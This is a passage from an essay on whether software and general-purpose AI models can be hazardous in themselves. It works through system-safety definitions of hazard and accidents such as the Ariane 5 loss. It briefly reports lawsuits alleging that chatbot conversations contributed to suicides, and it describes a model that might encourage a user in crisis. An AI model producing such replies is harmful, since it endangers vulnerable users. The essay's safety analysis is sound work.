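# Can software be hazardous on its own? The system-safety claim and general-purpose AI models

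## The claim and the engineering tradition behind it

System safety is the branch of engineering that tries to keep aircraft, chemical plants, medical devices and other complex equipment from killing people or destroying things they value. Its practitioners call any outcome they want to prevent a "loss". A "hazard" is roughly a state of the whole system that can lead to a loss, although standards bodies define the term in competing ways. Since at least the 1980s, many practitioners have held that software is never hazardous on its own, because it does harm only through the machinery it controls, the people who rely on it and the surroundings in which they work. The claim is in question again because companies now train AI models for almost any use, and somebody has to decide whether a danger belongs to the model or to the product around it.

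Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who had by then worked on software in dangerous systems for nearly forty years, put the claim most bluntly in her February 2020 column in Communications of the ACM, *Are You Sure Your Software Will Not Kill Anyone?* The first misconception she lists is "Software Itself Can Be Unsafe". NASA's *Software Safety Guidebook* (2004) had put the claim more gently: "Software, by itself, cannot injure you." The British standards body BSI's published summary of IEC/TR 80002-1, a 2009 International Electrotechnical Commission technical report for makers of medical devices, states that "software is not itself a hazard". The engineer James Uber had already written in *Software System Safety* (1988), a report for NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, that "Software by itself is harmless".

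All of them still held that software matters. NASA's next sentence is "But software does not exist by itself", and it then defines software as hazardous if it causes a hazard, controls one, detects failures, or supplies information that people use to make safety-critical decisions. The wider class of safety-critical software includes a program that reads and displays a temperature, if a human must shut the equipment down above some threshold. It may also include a simulation that never touches the equipment, if engineers change a design because of its results. An otherwise harmless program belongs there too if it shares a processor with a critical one and nothing adequately separates the two. "Hazardous" therefore describes a program's role, so the same code could enter or leave the class without being changed.

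### Why engineers began to say it

Leveson recalls in Communications of the ACM that, with few exceptions, software did not directly control dangerous equipment until about 1980. Before that, it mostly did calculations for people. Safety analysts were slow to adapt. Uber complained in 1988 that formal analyses of system safety had ignored the connection between software and hardware. At the time, about ten million lines of code controlled and monitored Space Shuttle equipment on the ground and in flight. The US military's system safety standard had no section on software hazard analysis until July 1987.

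Analysts' existing methods came from electromechanical equipment and dealt with reliability. Engineers estimated how often each part would break, combined the estimates into a figure for the whole system, and added spare parts where the figure was poor. Software does not wear out, and a spare copy of a program contains the same mistakes as the original. On the Space Shuttle, for example, four computers ran identical flight software so that the crew could survive the loss of a machine, and a fifth ran a separately written backup. On 10 April 1981, twenty minutes before the first scheduled orbital launch, the backup failed to start. Engineers traced the fault to the timing of the primary software, where someone had raised a constant about a year earlier for an unrelated reason. All four primary computers had the flaw, since, as Uber pointed out, their redundancy protected only against hardware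 failure.

Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) generalizes this into a distinction between reliability and safety. Reliability is the probability that a thing meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions, while safety is the absence of unacceptable losses, and neither implies the other. When the Mars Polar Lander unfolded its legs during descent, the movement caused spurious signals from the leg sensors, as engineers familiar with the legs would have expected. The signals met the program's written condition for touchdown, so the program shut off the descent engines about forty metres above the surface. The spacecraft crashed even though the legs and the software both did what their requirements specified. Increasing reliability can even reduce safety. A stronger pressure tank bursts less often, but it bursts at a higher pressure and may do more damage.

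The distinction is supported by some data as well as anecdote. Leveson cites a study by Lutz of 387 software errors that testers found in the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. The potentially hazardous errors came mostly from gaps between the written requirements and what the spacecraft needed, or from misunderstandings about how the software interfaced with the rest of the system. Leveson makes a stronger claim in her Communications of the ACM column: among the hundreds of software-related accidents she has seen, she knows of none in which programmers wrongly implemented requirements that were correct, complete and safe. This is one investigator's testimony, and it depends heavily on the word "complete", since a critic can name a requirement that should have ruled out almost any coding error. The IEC's report, as summarized by BSI, still treats incorrect coding as a route to harm separate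 from incorrect specification.

Specialists nonetheless share the broad view. Jackson, Millett and colleagues, who had edited a National Academies report on the subject, wrote to the magazine that their report identified the same misconceptions. They complained that Leveson had wrongly attributed to them the idea of designing software before writing its requirements, and she withdrew the claim.

### One control loop, step by step

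Four terms make the claim easier to examine. A component is any part considered by itself, such as a valve or a program. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) defines a system as a set of components that act together toward a common goal. The system boundary is the line an analyst draws between the system and its environment, and the handbook advises drawing it around whatever the designers have some power to change. A controller is the person, program or organisation that issues commands to a process and receives feedback from it.

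NASA uses the example of a tank that fills with gas through an inlet valve. Suppose the tank is safe up to 10 bar and a program should close the valve at 8. A sensor measures the pressure and sends the reading to the program, which is the controller. The program stores the reading in its process model, a record of the tank's pressure and whether the valve is open. If the record shows 8 bar, the program sends a command to close the valve. The command is only an electrical signal, so an actuator, here a motor on the valve, has to turn it into movement. Gas stops flowing into the tank, which is the controlled process, and the pressure levels off. The sensor then sends a new reading, and the cycle repeats.

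If the sensor sticks at 6 bar while the real pressure climbs past 10, the program leaves the valve open. That command is wrong, but a programmer who searched the code would find no bug, because the command would be right for a tank at 6 bar. According to Leveson's column, this kind of mismatch between the process model and the process is the most common cause of accidents that stem from a controller's unsafe action. Her examples include human controllers, such as a pilot who does not realise that the aircraft is stalling and so does not give the command that would save it.

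Roel Dobbe's *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) lists what any controller needs to keep a process safe: a goal that includes the safety constraints, a way to act on the process, a way to observe it, and an adequate model of it. The stuck sensor takes away the controller's ability to observe, and a jammed valve would take away its ability to act, even though the code is the same as when everything worked.

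NASA's version of the tank also has a mechanical relief valve that opens at a critical pressure whatever the program does. When the sensor sticks, the valve vents some gas from a tank that might otherwise burst. In Leveson and Thomas's terms, the excess pressure is the hazard, a system state that will lead to a loss in the worst surroundings, such as when a worker is standing beside the tank. The stuck sensor is a cause of that hazard. The worker's position may be outside the system boundary because the designers can't control it, just as the designers of a nuclear plant have some control over a release of radioactive material but none over the wind.

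Leveson's general theory of accidents, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), extends this loop to whole organisations. Older models describe an accident as a chain of events: moisture enters a tank, the metal corrodes, the weakened wall gives way, and fragments hit somebody. Engineers using these models look for a link to break. In STAMP, an accident happens because no person or mechanism enforced a constraint, such as "the pressure must stay below 10 bar". The enforcing loops form a hierarchy in which operators oversee the program, managers oversee the operators, and regulators oversee the managers. The 1984 chemical disaster at Bhopal, which killed at least 2,000 people, fits this pattern. Managers had switched off a refrigeration unit to save money, then raised the temperature alarm's threshold from 11 to 20 degrees Celsius because the chemical was now at nearly 20. The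 official explanations omitted these decisions because they started the chain with the worker who washed out a pipe that night. STAMP explains why accidents happen, and the hazard-analysis method STPA applies it to designs.

Leveson and Thomas also say when the older habit of studying parts one at a time works. The parts must behave the same alone as together, and no feedback loops or other indirect interactions may connect them. These conditions hold for the weight of an aircraft. Anyone who wants to judge an AI model by testing it alone has to argue that they hold, at least approximately, for the danger in question.

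### A component without a fixed job

A general-purpose model is an AI model that can do many unrelated tasks, such as the large language models behind chatbots and coding assistants. The legal definition reproduced with *Recital 100* of the EU AI Act similarly describes models that show significant generality, perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and can be built into many downstream systems. Like safety engineering, Recital 97 distinguishes components from systems. It classes general-purpose models as components, which become AI systems only when somebody adds further parts, such as a user interface.

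The tank's designers knew the gas, the valve and the limit before anyone wrote the program. A general-purpose model is awkward to assess in the same way because its developer trains it before other people decide what it is for. One customer may use it to draft letters, another may have it advise the operator who decides when to vent the tank, and a third may connect it to the valve. Under NASA's criteria, only the second and third uses are safety-critical, although all three customers have the same model.

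*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025) gives the two halves of this arrangement their names.

Upstream work covers training, fine-tuning and the risk controls that a model's developer can add. Downstream work is traditional safety engineering, which assesses a product in the setting where people use it. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* uses the example of a humanoid robot, which poses quite different risks in a care home and in a factory and needs different controls in each.

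Missing requirements are a further difficulty. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson defines failure only relative to requirements and assumed conditions. If a driver brakes too late and hits the car in front, the brakes have not failed, because nobody designed them to stop a car in that distance. Where there are no requirements, no behaviour counts as a failure. A developer can write general rules of conduct for a model, but those rules will not contain the tank's 10-bar limit. In a later column for *Communications of the ACM*, the developers of STPA ask how anyone will assure that an AI component meets the safety requirements that a system's designers give it. They offer no answer, and they assume that there is a system and a designer.

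Dobbe argues that technical choices about the model alone cannot make an AI system safe, and that the analysis has to include the context of use, the people affected and the institutions around them. One of his cases is predictive policing, where officers may still make more arrests in neighbourhoods that they already over-police, even after developers correct the model's outputs for bias. The argument is persuasive for that case, but predictive policing has a known purpose, so an analyst can say where to draw the boundary of the analysis. NASA's problem was easier for a similar reason when it planned artificial intelligence for its Space Station in the 1980s. The requirements that Uber quotes called for expert systems "initially for well-defined and structured applications", a restriction that general-purpose models lack.

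### Three readings of the claim

People who repeat that software is never hazardous by itself may mean at least three different things, and evidence for one does not necessarily support the others.

Taken literally, the claim is that software is never a hazard, because a hazard is a state of a system and a program is only a component. The IEC's sentence has this form. Whether the claim is true depends more on the definition of hazard than on any experiment. Leveson herself allows in her Communications of the ACM column that components can have hazards of their own, such as a valve with edges sharp enough to cut the person handling it, though she adds that these are usually not the hazards of interest. A critic could reply that a general-purpose model is more like the sharp valve than like the tank's control program, because its hazards stay with it in whatever system it is used.

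The claim can also be about evidence, meaning that nobody can show that software is safe by examining it in isolation. Leveson holds this firmly, and cites guidance software that worked in the Ariane 4 rocket but led to the loss of an Ariane 5. This version of the claim could be true even if some programs were hazardous on their own. It also leaves open whether tests on an isolated component could show that it is dangerous. The difference between showing safety and showing danger matters a lot for general-purpose models, because a developer who tests a model before release is testing it without most of the systems it will join.

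The claim can also be read as advice that engineers should identify hazards at the level of the system and eliminate or control them there. NASA requires two independent controls for each cause of a critical hazard and three for each cause of a catastrophic one, and its examples include different kinds of control. A hardwired timer can screen out a program's invalid commands, a second processor can check the first, and an operator who sees a bad reading can stop the process. The software may still need to change. Leveson argues that analysts can trace a system hazard down to the behaviour of components but cannot work upward from the components to the hazard. For the tank, this analysis might lead to a new requirement that the program treat a sensor as unreliable if its reading has not changed for an hour. With a general-purpose model, the people who know the system well enough to trace the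 hazard often cannot retrain the model.

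## What counts as a hazard

The claim that software is never a hazard, taken literally, is true under some published definitions of "hazard" and doubtful under others. Safety professionals have never agreed on a definition. The Australian Institute of Health & Safety's *Hazard as a Concept* (2024), a survey for people who manage workplace safety, collects definitions in which a hazard is a potential, a source, a situation, a thing or a source of energy, and recommends none of them.

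The choice of what to call the hazard affects who is expected to deal with it. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international standards bodies for people who draft safety standards, ranks removing a hazard through design above adding guards, and guards above warning the user. If an AI model is the hazard, the redesign falls first to the company that trained it. If the hazard is a state of the product around the model, the product's designers may be able to deal with it themselves.

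### Four definitions

Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* defines a hazard as a "system state or set of conditions" that will lead to a loss when combined with some worst-case set of conditions in the environment. She applies the word to an aircraft that flies too close to a mountain rather than to the mountain itself, as people in aviation often do, because designers can do something about the aircraft. She also rejects the common phrase "has the potential to do harm", since almost every state of a system has that potential. For example, any aircraft in the air might crash, but an air transport system has to let aircraft fly, so the hazard is two aircraft flying closer together than the minimum separation.

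Leveson and Thomas turn this into three tests. A hazard must be a state of the whole system, not a component's fault or a feature of the surroundings. It must lead to a loss in some worst-case environment. And it must be something to prevent, which rules out states the system needs to be in to do its work. "Brake failure" fails the first test because it names a component. A software bug fails it too, so under this definition the literal claim that software cannot be hazardous on its own is true more or less by stipulation.

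ISO/IEC's guide defines a hazard much more briefly, as a "potential source of harm". It uses a separate term, "hazardous situation", for circumstances in which people, property or the environment are exposed to a hazard. Neither definition limits hazards to systems, or to states that designers want to avoid. ISO/IEC holds that all products and systems include hazards.

ISO 14971, the risk-management standard for medical devices, has the same two definitions, and an example from the Johner Institute, which advises manufacturers, shows how broad they are. Because of a bug, a program displays the wrong medicine, and the patient takes it and goes into allergic shock. The bug, the display and the medicine are all potential sources of harm, so all three are hazards under the standard's wording. Many manufacturers adopt a narrower definition of their own to avoid disputes. Some count only the last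 link before the patient's exposure, which is the wrong medicine, and others count the device's observable malfunction, which is the wrong display. Under either definition, the bug is a root cause rather than a hazard. The IEC's statement that software is not itself a hazard, written for the same industry, fits these narrower definitions better than it fits the standard's own wording.

The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, defines a hazard as a "real or potential condition" that could lead to a mishap, meaning an unplanned event that causes unintentional death, injury or damage. Like Leveson's definition, this makes a hazard a condition rather than an object. The condition need not actually lead to a mishap, and the word "potential" lets analysts list conditions that do not exist yet. The standard uses a separate term, "hazardous material", for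 things that could cause harm because of their chemical, physical, toxicological or biological nature, a list that does not obviously cover software. *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) describes a September 2023 revision that added harm to civilians, but none of the changes it lists affects the definition of hazard.

NASA's definition is that a hazard exists wherever there is "a potential risk situation" that could cause a mishap or help to cause one. This definition is broad, but NASA separates hazards from their causes, which include software defects, hardware defects, operator errors and unexpected inputs. Under these terms, a program that NASA calls "hazardous software" is not itself a hazard.

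Under an older definition, which the Australian Institute of Health & Safety traces to a 1961 publication by Gibson, a hazard is a source of potentially damaging energy, which excludes software. The institute finds this definition useful for understanding what causes injuries and for identifying hazards in advance, but less useful where disease appears forty years after exposure, as with asbestos, or where two hazards combine, as when certain chemicals make noise more damaging to hearing. The definition is also hard to reconcile with ISO 14971, whose examples of hazards include incorrect information on a display, according to the Johner Institute.

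### Hazard, cause, failure, harm and risk

*Engineering a Safer World* uses the example of an automatic door, which helps to distinguish five words that people often confuse. A train builder might reuse a door program from an office building, where it was sensible to open the door whenever somebody pressed the button so that people could escape a fire. On the train, the doors would open if a passenger leaned on the button between stations.

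The hazard is the state of the train: it is moving with its doors open. The harm, if any, is a passenger's broken leg. The cause is a rule that suited a building but does not suit a train. Nothing failed, because the program, the button and the motor all met their specifications. A motor that jammed with the doors shut would have failed without causing this hazard, though it might have contributed to a different one, since passengers need to get out if the train catches fire. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, so it can change while the hazard stays the same. Open doors on a packed express carry more risk than open doors on an empty train moving slowly into a depot.

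Official lists of hazards have often included failures of control. The Australian Institute of Health & Safety found government bodies that gave "inadequate management systems" and poorly guarded machines as examples of hazards. It argues that counting such failures would create millions of hazards, make the word meaningless, and distract people from the thing that needed controlling. On this view, a weak content filter on a chatbot would be a failure of control, and an analyst would still have to identify what the filter was supposed to block.

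The institute sees the same confusion in a training course that told workers that some items are hazardous by nature, while others become hazardous only through careless use. This distinction is crude, but it is close to what people disagree about when they ask whether a general-purpose model is dangerous in itself.

### The same cases under each definition

The table applies the four definitions to six cases. The sources do not directly address most of these cases, so many entries are interpretations of the sources' wording.

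| Case | *Engineering a Safer World* | ISO/IEC | Department of Defense | NASA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle of poison in a locked store | No; the hazard would be poison out of containment | Yes, but no hazardous situation | A hazardous material, and probably a hazard | Probably, with the lock as a control |
| Valve with sharp edges | Yes for the valve alone, rarely for the plant | Yes | Yes, with low severity | Yes |
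| Gun fired in an empty desert | Depends on how the analyst words the hazard | Yes, but no hazardous situation | Probably, with low risk | Probably, with low risk |
| Gun fired in a crowded mall | Yes | Yes, and a hazardous situation | Yes, with high risk | Yes |
| Flight-control program on a shelf | No | Arguable; a bug in it would count | No; a bug is a possible causal factor | No; a bug is a possible hazard cause |
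| General-purpose model on a server with no users | No | Arguable | No; a possible causal factor | No; a possible hazard cause |

The poison example shows the difference between defining a hazard as a thing and defining it as a state. *Hazard and Risk*, from Ireland's Health and Safety Authority, lists locking substances away as a way to "isolate the hazard", which implies that the hazard still exists once the substance is locked up. The Department of Defense reserves its "eliminated" level for hazards that are no longer present, and training, warnings and protective equipment are not enough to reach it. Leveson defines a hazard as a state, so for her a store that keeps its poison locked up is working as intended and is not in a hazardous state.

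In her Communications of the ACM column, Leveson suggests that firing a gun into an empty desert could count as safe, while the same shot in a crowded mall could not. But in *Engineering a Safer World*, she treats a release of toxic chemicals as a hazard even when nobody is nearby, and calls the outcome an incident because no loss followed. By that reasoning, the desert shot is also a hazard. She could avoid this conclusion by describing the hazard as a relationship, "the gun fires towards people", as she does with an aircraft too close to a mountain. The desert shot would then not be a hazard. Both descriptions seem to fit her definition, so it doesn't settle whether the desert shot is a hazard. The example is easier to describe with ISO/IEC's two terms, since the gun is a hazard in both places but creates a hazardous situation only in the mall.

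The general-purpose model and the flight-control program seem different, but no column clearly separates them, which is a reason to doubt that definitions can settle the matter. The flight-control program needs an aircraft before it can hurt anybody, and usually a mistake in its requirements too. A model might do damage through a text box, with no mistake in its code, if somebody asks it for the wrong thing.

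### When the component is most of the system

Leveson concedes that components can have hazards of their own, but writes in Communications of the ACM that these are usually of little interest "when the component is not the entire system of interest". A model in a chat service comes close to being the entire system. The rest of the product may be little more than a text box, an account check and a filter, and the model writes nearly everything the user reads.

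But whether a fault is connected to the component's job probably matters more than the model's share of the product. The valve's sharp edges have nothing to do with its job, so smoothing them would not make a nuclear plant any less likely to release radiation. A model's dangerous outputs come from the same process as its useful ones. If it produces false statements when its developer tests it alone, it may also produce them when it is used to advise the operator of a pressure tank. The fault might not matter in a particular product, such as one that only sorts holiday photographs, but nobody can dismiss it in advance as they can dismiss the valve's edges.

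The automatic door may be a better comparison than the valve. *Engineering a Safer World* points out that a door can close on somebody wherever it is installed, so an analyst can identify that hazard by considering the door alone. Opening between stations is a hazard only on a train. A general-purpose model plausibly has hazards of both kinds. Giving a stranger workable instructions for making a poison is like the closing door, because it is dangerous in almost any product, while leaving the tank's valve open is like the train door, because it requires a tank. "Not of interest" fairly describes what a study of the model alone could show about the tank, but not the poison instructions, even though they need a reader who will use them, just as the closing door needs somebody in the doorway.

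### The worst case and the developer's boundary

Leveson asks analysts to assume unfavourable surroundings because designers seldom control them. A chemical plant's designers cannot count on a favourable wind, or stop people from building houses next to a plant built in empty country, so they treat any uncontrolled release as the hazard. What counts as hazard and what counts as environment therefore depends on the system boundary. *Engineering a Safer World* calls the choice of boundary "arbitrary", so Leveson recommends a practical one, drawn around what the designers can control. A local government that analysed the plant and the town together could also include planning rules and evacuation in the system.

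A company that trains a model and sells access to it through its own servers controls the training, the filters and the list of customers, but it has little control over what a customer does with an answer. If the system boundary is drawn around what the company controls, an answer that leaves the servers is like a chemical that leaves the plant. Under the worst-case clause, the company must then assume that the reader is malicious or careless and that there are no further safeguards. Leveson's definition is therefore stricter for developers than the slogan about software suggests. The slogan still holds literally, because the system in a hazardous state is the whole service, including its staff, servers and filters, and the model is one component of it.

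If the clause were applied without limit, almost everything would count as a hazard. Even a correct chemistry lesson leads to a loss if the worst possible student is listening. *Definitions and Terminology*, a glossary for safety engineers, makes the same objection to a definition in which a hazard is anything that would cause an accident in some "reachable" state of the environment, meaning one that could plausibly occur. In its example, a violent storm is reachable, so every routine airline flight would be a hazard. The glossary leaves fixing the definition to further research.

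Leveson addresses this problem by excluding the states that a system must be in to accomplish its mission. This works for the airliner but less well for a general-purpose model, because nobody has fixed the model's mission. Explaining chemistry is a normal part of the model's work, but it could also help a poisoner. A developer can decide which explanations belong to the mission, but that is a policy decision, and the definition doesn't specify how to make it.

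Other sources set different limits. ISO/IEC tells standards writers to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use that the supplier did not intend but that can result from readily predictable human behaviour. That would cover at least the poisoners a developer can predict. The Department of Defense defines a mishap as unintentional, so its standard arguably excludes deliberate poisoning. *Definitions and Terminology* favours defining a hazard as something that substantially raises risk without making an accident certain. This definition may suit models best, since an analyst could ask how much a model's answer adds to what a poisoner could find in a library, but someone must choose that comparison and decide how large an increase in risk is substantial.

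The words "will lead to a loss" cause a separate difficulty. In Leveson's earlier wording, a hazard together with conditions in the environment leads "inevitably" to an accident. Peter Ladkin tested that wording in 1998 on a toy system with two parts, x and y, and an environment with one part, z. Each part can move from setting 1 to 2 and then to 3. Only one part moves at a time, and every available move is equally likely. Both x and y start at 1, while z is equally likely to start at any setting. The loss occurs when x is at 1, y is at 2 and z is at 3.

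When x is at 1 and y is at 2, the system is in a hazardous state, because a bad enough environment makes the loss inevitable. When x and y are both at 1, the system is not in a hazardous state, because even if z has reached 3, x might move next instead of y. But if y moves next, the loss happens immediately. The total probability of loss is 49/162, or about 30 per cent. Of this, 39/162 comes from runs in which the environment turned bad first and the system went straight from a non-hazardous state to the loss. Ladkin argues that replacing "inevitably" with a probability threshold does not help, because a threshold low enough to count the starting state as hazardous would also count every state from which an accident is possible.

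The toy system is artificial, but AI products can be in much the same position. Suppose a company lets a model read its email and make payments, and a fraudulent invoice is already in the inbox. The loss is not inevitable, because the model may refuse to pay. But the worst-case environmental condition is already present, and whether the loss occurs now depends only on the model. An analyst who insists on "will lead" could leave this state off the list of hazards, though the company would surely want it included.

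Drawing the boundary around what designers control also gives them an incentive to control less. In *Engineering a Safer World*, designers are responsible only for what they can control, including any requirements that the designers of a larger system pass down to them. They must also inform others, as a chemical plant's designers inform emergency planners. A developer that publishes its model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, gives up most of its control over later use, so by Leveson's rule it would be responsible for less. Dobbe would let the designer of a predictive policing system draw a wider boundary, one that includes the places where the data originate and where the police use the tool, and would assign responsibility for the rest through institutions. The worst-case clause also counters this incentive. Before publication, the developer still controls whether to publish,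 and it has to assume an environment in which anybody can run the model with the safeguards removed.

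## The arguments for the claim: energy, reuse and interaction

Definitions do not settle whether software can be hazardous, so a lot depends on why engineers say it can't. They usually give one of three reasons: software has no energy that could hurt anybody, the same program can be safe in one machine and disastrous in another, or accidents happen even when every part works. All three contain some truth, but they support different readings of the claim.

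### Energy

The energy argument appears most clearly in McDermid (2002), in *Software Hazard and Safety Analysis*, a tutorial paper from the University of York. In outline:

1. Damage to life, property or the environment happens either because energy moves in an uncontrolled or unintended way, or because something fails to contain a harmful material, such as a toxin.
2. Software is not a harmful material and does not hold much energy.
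3. Software can therefore do damage only through something else, such as a machine that it controls.
4. Software is therefore neither safe nor unsafe of itself.

Leveson also argues that software releases only bits, which a machine may use as a control signal. She is more cautious than McDermid, writing that physical harm "usually" requires physical energy, and she notes that the view of accidents as uncontrolled energy is an old one.

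The conclusion depends on a premise that McDermid leaves unstated, that nothing is unsafe of itself if it does damage only through something else. This premise is too broad, since it also exempts faulty hardware. A relief valve that has rusted shut holds no more energy than a working one, and it hurts people only through the gas in the tank. Worn brake pads hurt people only through the moving car, yet McDermid gives the loss of braking on a car as an example of a hazard. If the argument works for software, it works for most of the hardware that controls machinery, so it does not depend on software consisting of bits. Leveson would probably accept this, since she thinks safety belongs to systems rather than to components of any kind.

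The premise that damage needs energy or a harmful material also covers fewer kinds of loss than it seems to. McDermid is concerned with life, property and the environment, while Leveson's losses include failed missions. A space telescope that sends back corrupted data has failed its mission even if nothing has broken. Leveson had criticised energy-based models of accidents in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), because missing or incorrect information can lead to physical, scientific or financial losses. Her version of the claim does not need the energy premise, since a system can be in a hazardous state without releasing any energy.

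Ransomware directly tests the energy argument. Criminals use it to encrypt an organisation's files and then demand payment for the key, and the only machine it needs is an ordinary computer with files that somebody values. In an attack on a hospital, nothing burns, bursts or leaks, but the hospital loses its records, and patients may suffer because staff have to postpone operations. A defender of the argument could reply that the disease, not the software, harms a patient whose operation is late. That may save the premise in the patients' case, but not in the case of the records, if data count as property. The defender could also say that software is an abstraction and that only a running computer can encrypt anything. That is true, but in the same sense software cannot add two numbers, so this defence makes the claim true only by making it trivial.

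Losses of this kind can happen without a crime. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes a badly formatted update to a popular security program that stopped a large fraction of the world's computers and disrupted transport and financial markets. The damage came from what the computers stopped doing and did not depend on the amount of energy in them.

The energy argument applies better to cases where a clinician relies on wrong information. Kroll and colleagues give the example of a model that helped to decide which high-risk patients should get extra care. Its developers used the cost of patients' past healthcare as a stand-in for how ill they were. Black patients in the United States spend far less on care than other patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The model did its damage through something else, as McDermid says software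 must, because people acted on the scores and illness did the physical harm. But knowing this does not help anyone find the remedy, which is to predict something other than cost.

Kroll and colleagues also imagine a nurse who must check a medical chatbot's advice, and who takes the blame when the chatbot recommends a medicine that the patient should not have. The medicine is a harmful material and the nurse is the person who releases it, so McDermid's premises hold. But a hospital that thought only about energy and toxins would start with how it stores its medicines, when the problem is the advice and the information the nurse has for checking it.

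In the most difficult cases, there is no machine or professional between the software's output and the person who reads it. Families in the United States have sued chatbot companies, including Character.AI and OpenAI, alleging that conversations with their products contributed to relatives' suicides. It is hard to establish what caused any particular suicide, but if the allegations are even partly true, text produced by software contributed to harming the person who read it. A defender of the energy premise would have to say that the energy came from the person's own act. That position may be consistent, but it doesn't help anyone trying to prevent further deaths.

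### The person as the controlled process

Systems engineers have a better reply. In Leveson's control loop, people as well as machines can be controllers, actuators or sensors. An analyst could extend this by treating the user of a chatbot as the controlled process. The chatbot's replies are the commands, the user's messages are the feedback, and what the model has inferred about the user's state of mind is its process model. If a user in crisis writes as though the subject were a character in a novel, the model may produce a reply that would suit a novelist. This is the same kind of mismatch as the one between the stuck sensor's reading and the real pressure in the tank. The hazard is then a state of the whole service, in which somebody at risk of suicide is receiving encouragement, so the claim still holds when read literally.

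The claim does not depend on the energy argument, since text affects a reader through its meaning. The comparison between a user and a tank is also imperfect because the user, unlike a tank, has purposes and decides when to start a conversation, what to ask and whether to believe the answer. The user is a controller too, and the model and user act on each other.

The tank also differed from a chatbot in having a mechanical relief valve that opened regardless of what the program did. A chatbot company can add safeguards outside the model, such as age checks, limits on long sessions or a handover to a human counsellor, but a handover works only if the model or some other program recognises the crisis in time. Even with these safeguards, most of the words that reach the user come from the model. An analyst could therefore analyse the whole system, as Leveson recommends, and still write most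 of the safety requirements for the model.

The energy argument thus supports the literal reading of the claim, but only for physical losses. It does not help settle whether testing a program in isolation can show that the program is safe or dangerous, because that does not depend on how much energy the program holds. In practice, the argument is useful to engineers when there is energy to limit or a toxin to contain, and a chatbot that only produces text involves neither.

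### Reuse: the same code on two rockets

The reuse argument makes no assumption about energy:

1. A program worked safely in Ariane 4, a European rocket.
2. Practically the same program led to the destruction of an Ariane 5.
3. If safety belonged to the program alone, the program would have been equally safe in both.
4. Safety therefore does not belong to the program alone.

The official investigation report, the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), shows in detail how the program's surroundings made the difference. The program ran in the inertial reference system, a unit that measures a rocket's orientation and movement. It sends these measurements to the main computer, which steers by swivelling the engine nozzles. Ariane 5 carried two of these units with identical hardware and software, one active and one on standby.

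Part of the program aligned the unit's sensors before launch, assuming that the rocket was standing still. Its results were meaningless after lift-off. On Ariane 4 it kept running for 50 seconds after the unit entered flight mode, so that a late pause in the countdown would not force the launch team to repeat an alignment that took 45 minutes or more. The feature had proved useful once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different preparation sequence and did not need it, but the project kept it for commonality with Ariane 4.

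Among other values, this function calculated the "horizontal bias", which is related to the horizontal velocity that the unit senses. The program stored it as a 64-bit floating-point number, which can hold very large values, and then converted it to a 16-bit signed integer, which can hold only whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. On Ariane 4 the value could not reach that limit during the relevant seconds, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast. The board says that the value was too large for 16 bits when the conversion failed, but does not give the value.

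The times below are measured from the start of the main engine's ignition sequence on 4 June 1996. The last one follows from the 50-second setting.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −3 s | The reference units enter flight mode, with the alignment function still running |
| About 7 s | Lift-off |
| 36.7 s | The conversion fails in the standby unit, which shuts itself down |
| About 0.05 s later | The active unit fails in the same way and sends out diagnostic data |
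| Shortly afterwards | The main computer treats the diagnostic data as flight data and swings the nozzles to correct a deviation that has not happened |
| 39 s | The rocket, now at more than 20 degrees to the airflow, breaks up and its self-destruct system fires |
| 47 s | The alignment function would have switched off |

The developers had analysed every operation that could cause this kind of error and found seven variables at risk. They protected only four, to keep the processor's workload below 80 per cent. They reasoned that the other three, including the horizontal bias, either had physical limits or a large margin of safety. That reasoning was wrong for Ariane 5's trajectory, which the project partners had agreed to leave out of the specification that the unit's supplier worked from. The specification also required the processor to shut down after any such error. That is sensible if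 one unit has a random hardware fault and a healthy one is on standby, but here the standby unit had already stopped for the same reason.

The argument is valid, and its premises are close enough to true. But the program had the same flaw on both rockets, since a bias above 32,767 would have stopped the processor on either one. It was "safe in Ariane 4" only in the sense that its surroundings never triggered the flaw. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board and Leveson do not appear to disagree about the facts of the accident, but the Board attributed the failure to "specification and design errors in the software", whereas Leveson says the whole system was unsafe, not the software.

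The case gives mixed support to the reading of the claim that concerns evidence. The board saw a definite risk in assuming that the unit was sound because it had passed its own qualification tests or had flown on Ariane 4. This strongly supports the view that nobody can show software to be safe by examining it in isolation. But the board also concluded that a ground test of the unit, using simulated acceleration signals and a turntable to imitate the rocket's rotation, would have exposed the failure. That test would have required Ariane 5's predicted trajectory but not the rocket itself. Testing a component on its own can therefore reveal a danger if the testers know roughly which conditions to simulate.

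Analysts can also find dangers by reading code. McDermid reports that analysts reviewing software for the C-130J, a military transport aircraft, found around 50 anomalies that might have been critical to safety, in a project covering about 550,000 lines. The developers removed them in later versions. The analysts examined everything at first and later concentrated on the parts relevant to the aircraft's known hazards, so even this work took the system into account. In Leveson's experience, coding errors never cause accidents when the requirements are sound, but the C-130J findings suggest that this may be partly because people catch many such errors first.

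### The 737 MAX and the tanker

People also use the Boeing 737 MAX to illustrate the dangers of reuse, but the program involved was new to the airliner. Called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), it pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. Boeing had already put a system of the same name on the KC-46, an Air Force refuelling tanker. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the tanker needs it because its balance shifts as it moves and offloads fuel. Kroll and colleagues write that Boeing told regulators that the system's successful record on the tanker was sufficient evidence for the airliner. Two 737 MAX aircraft then crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

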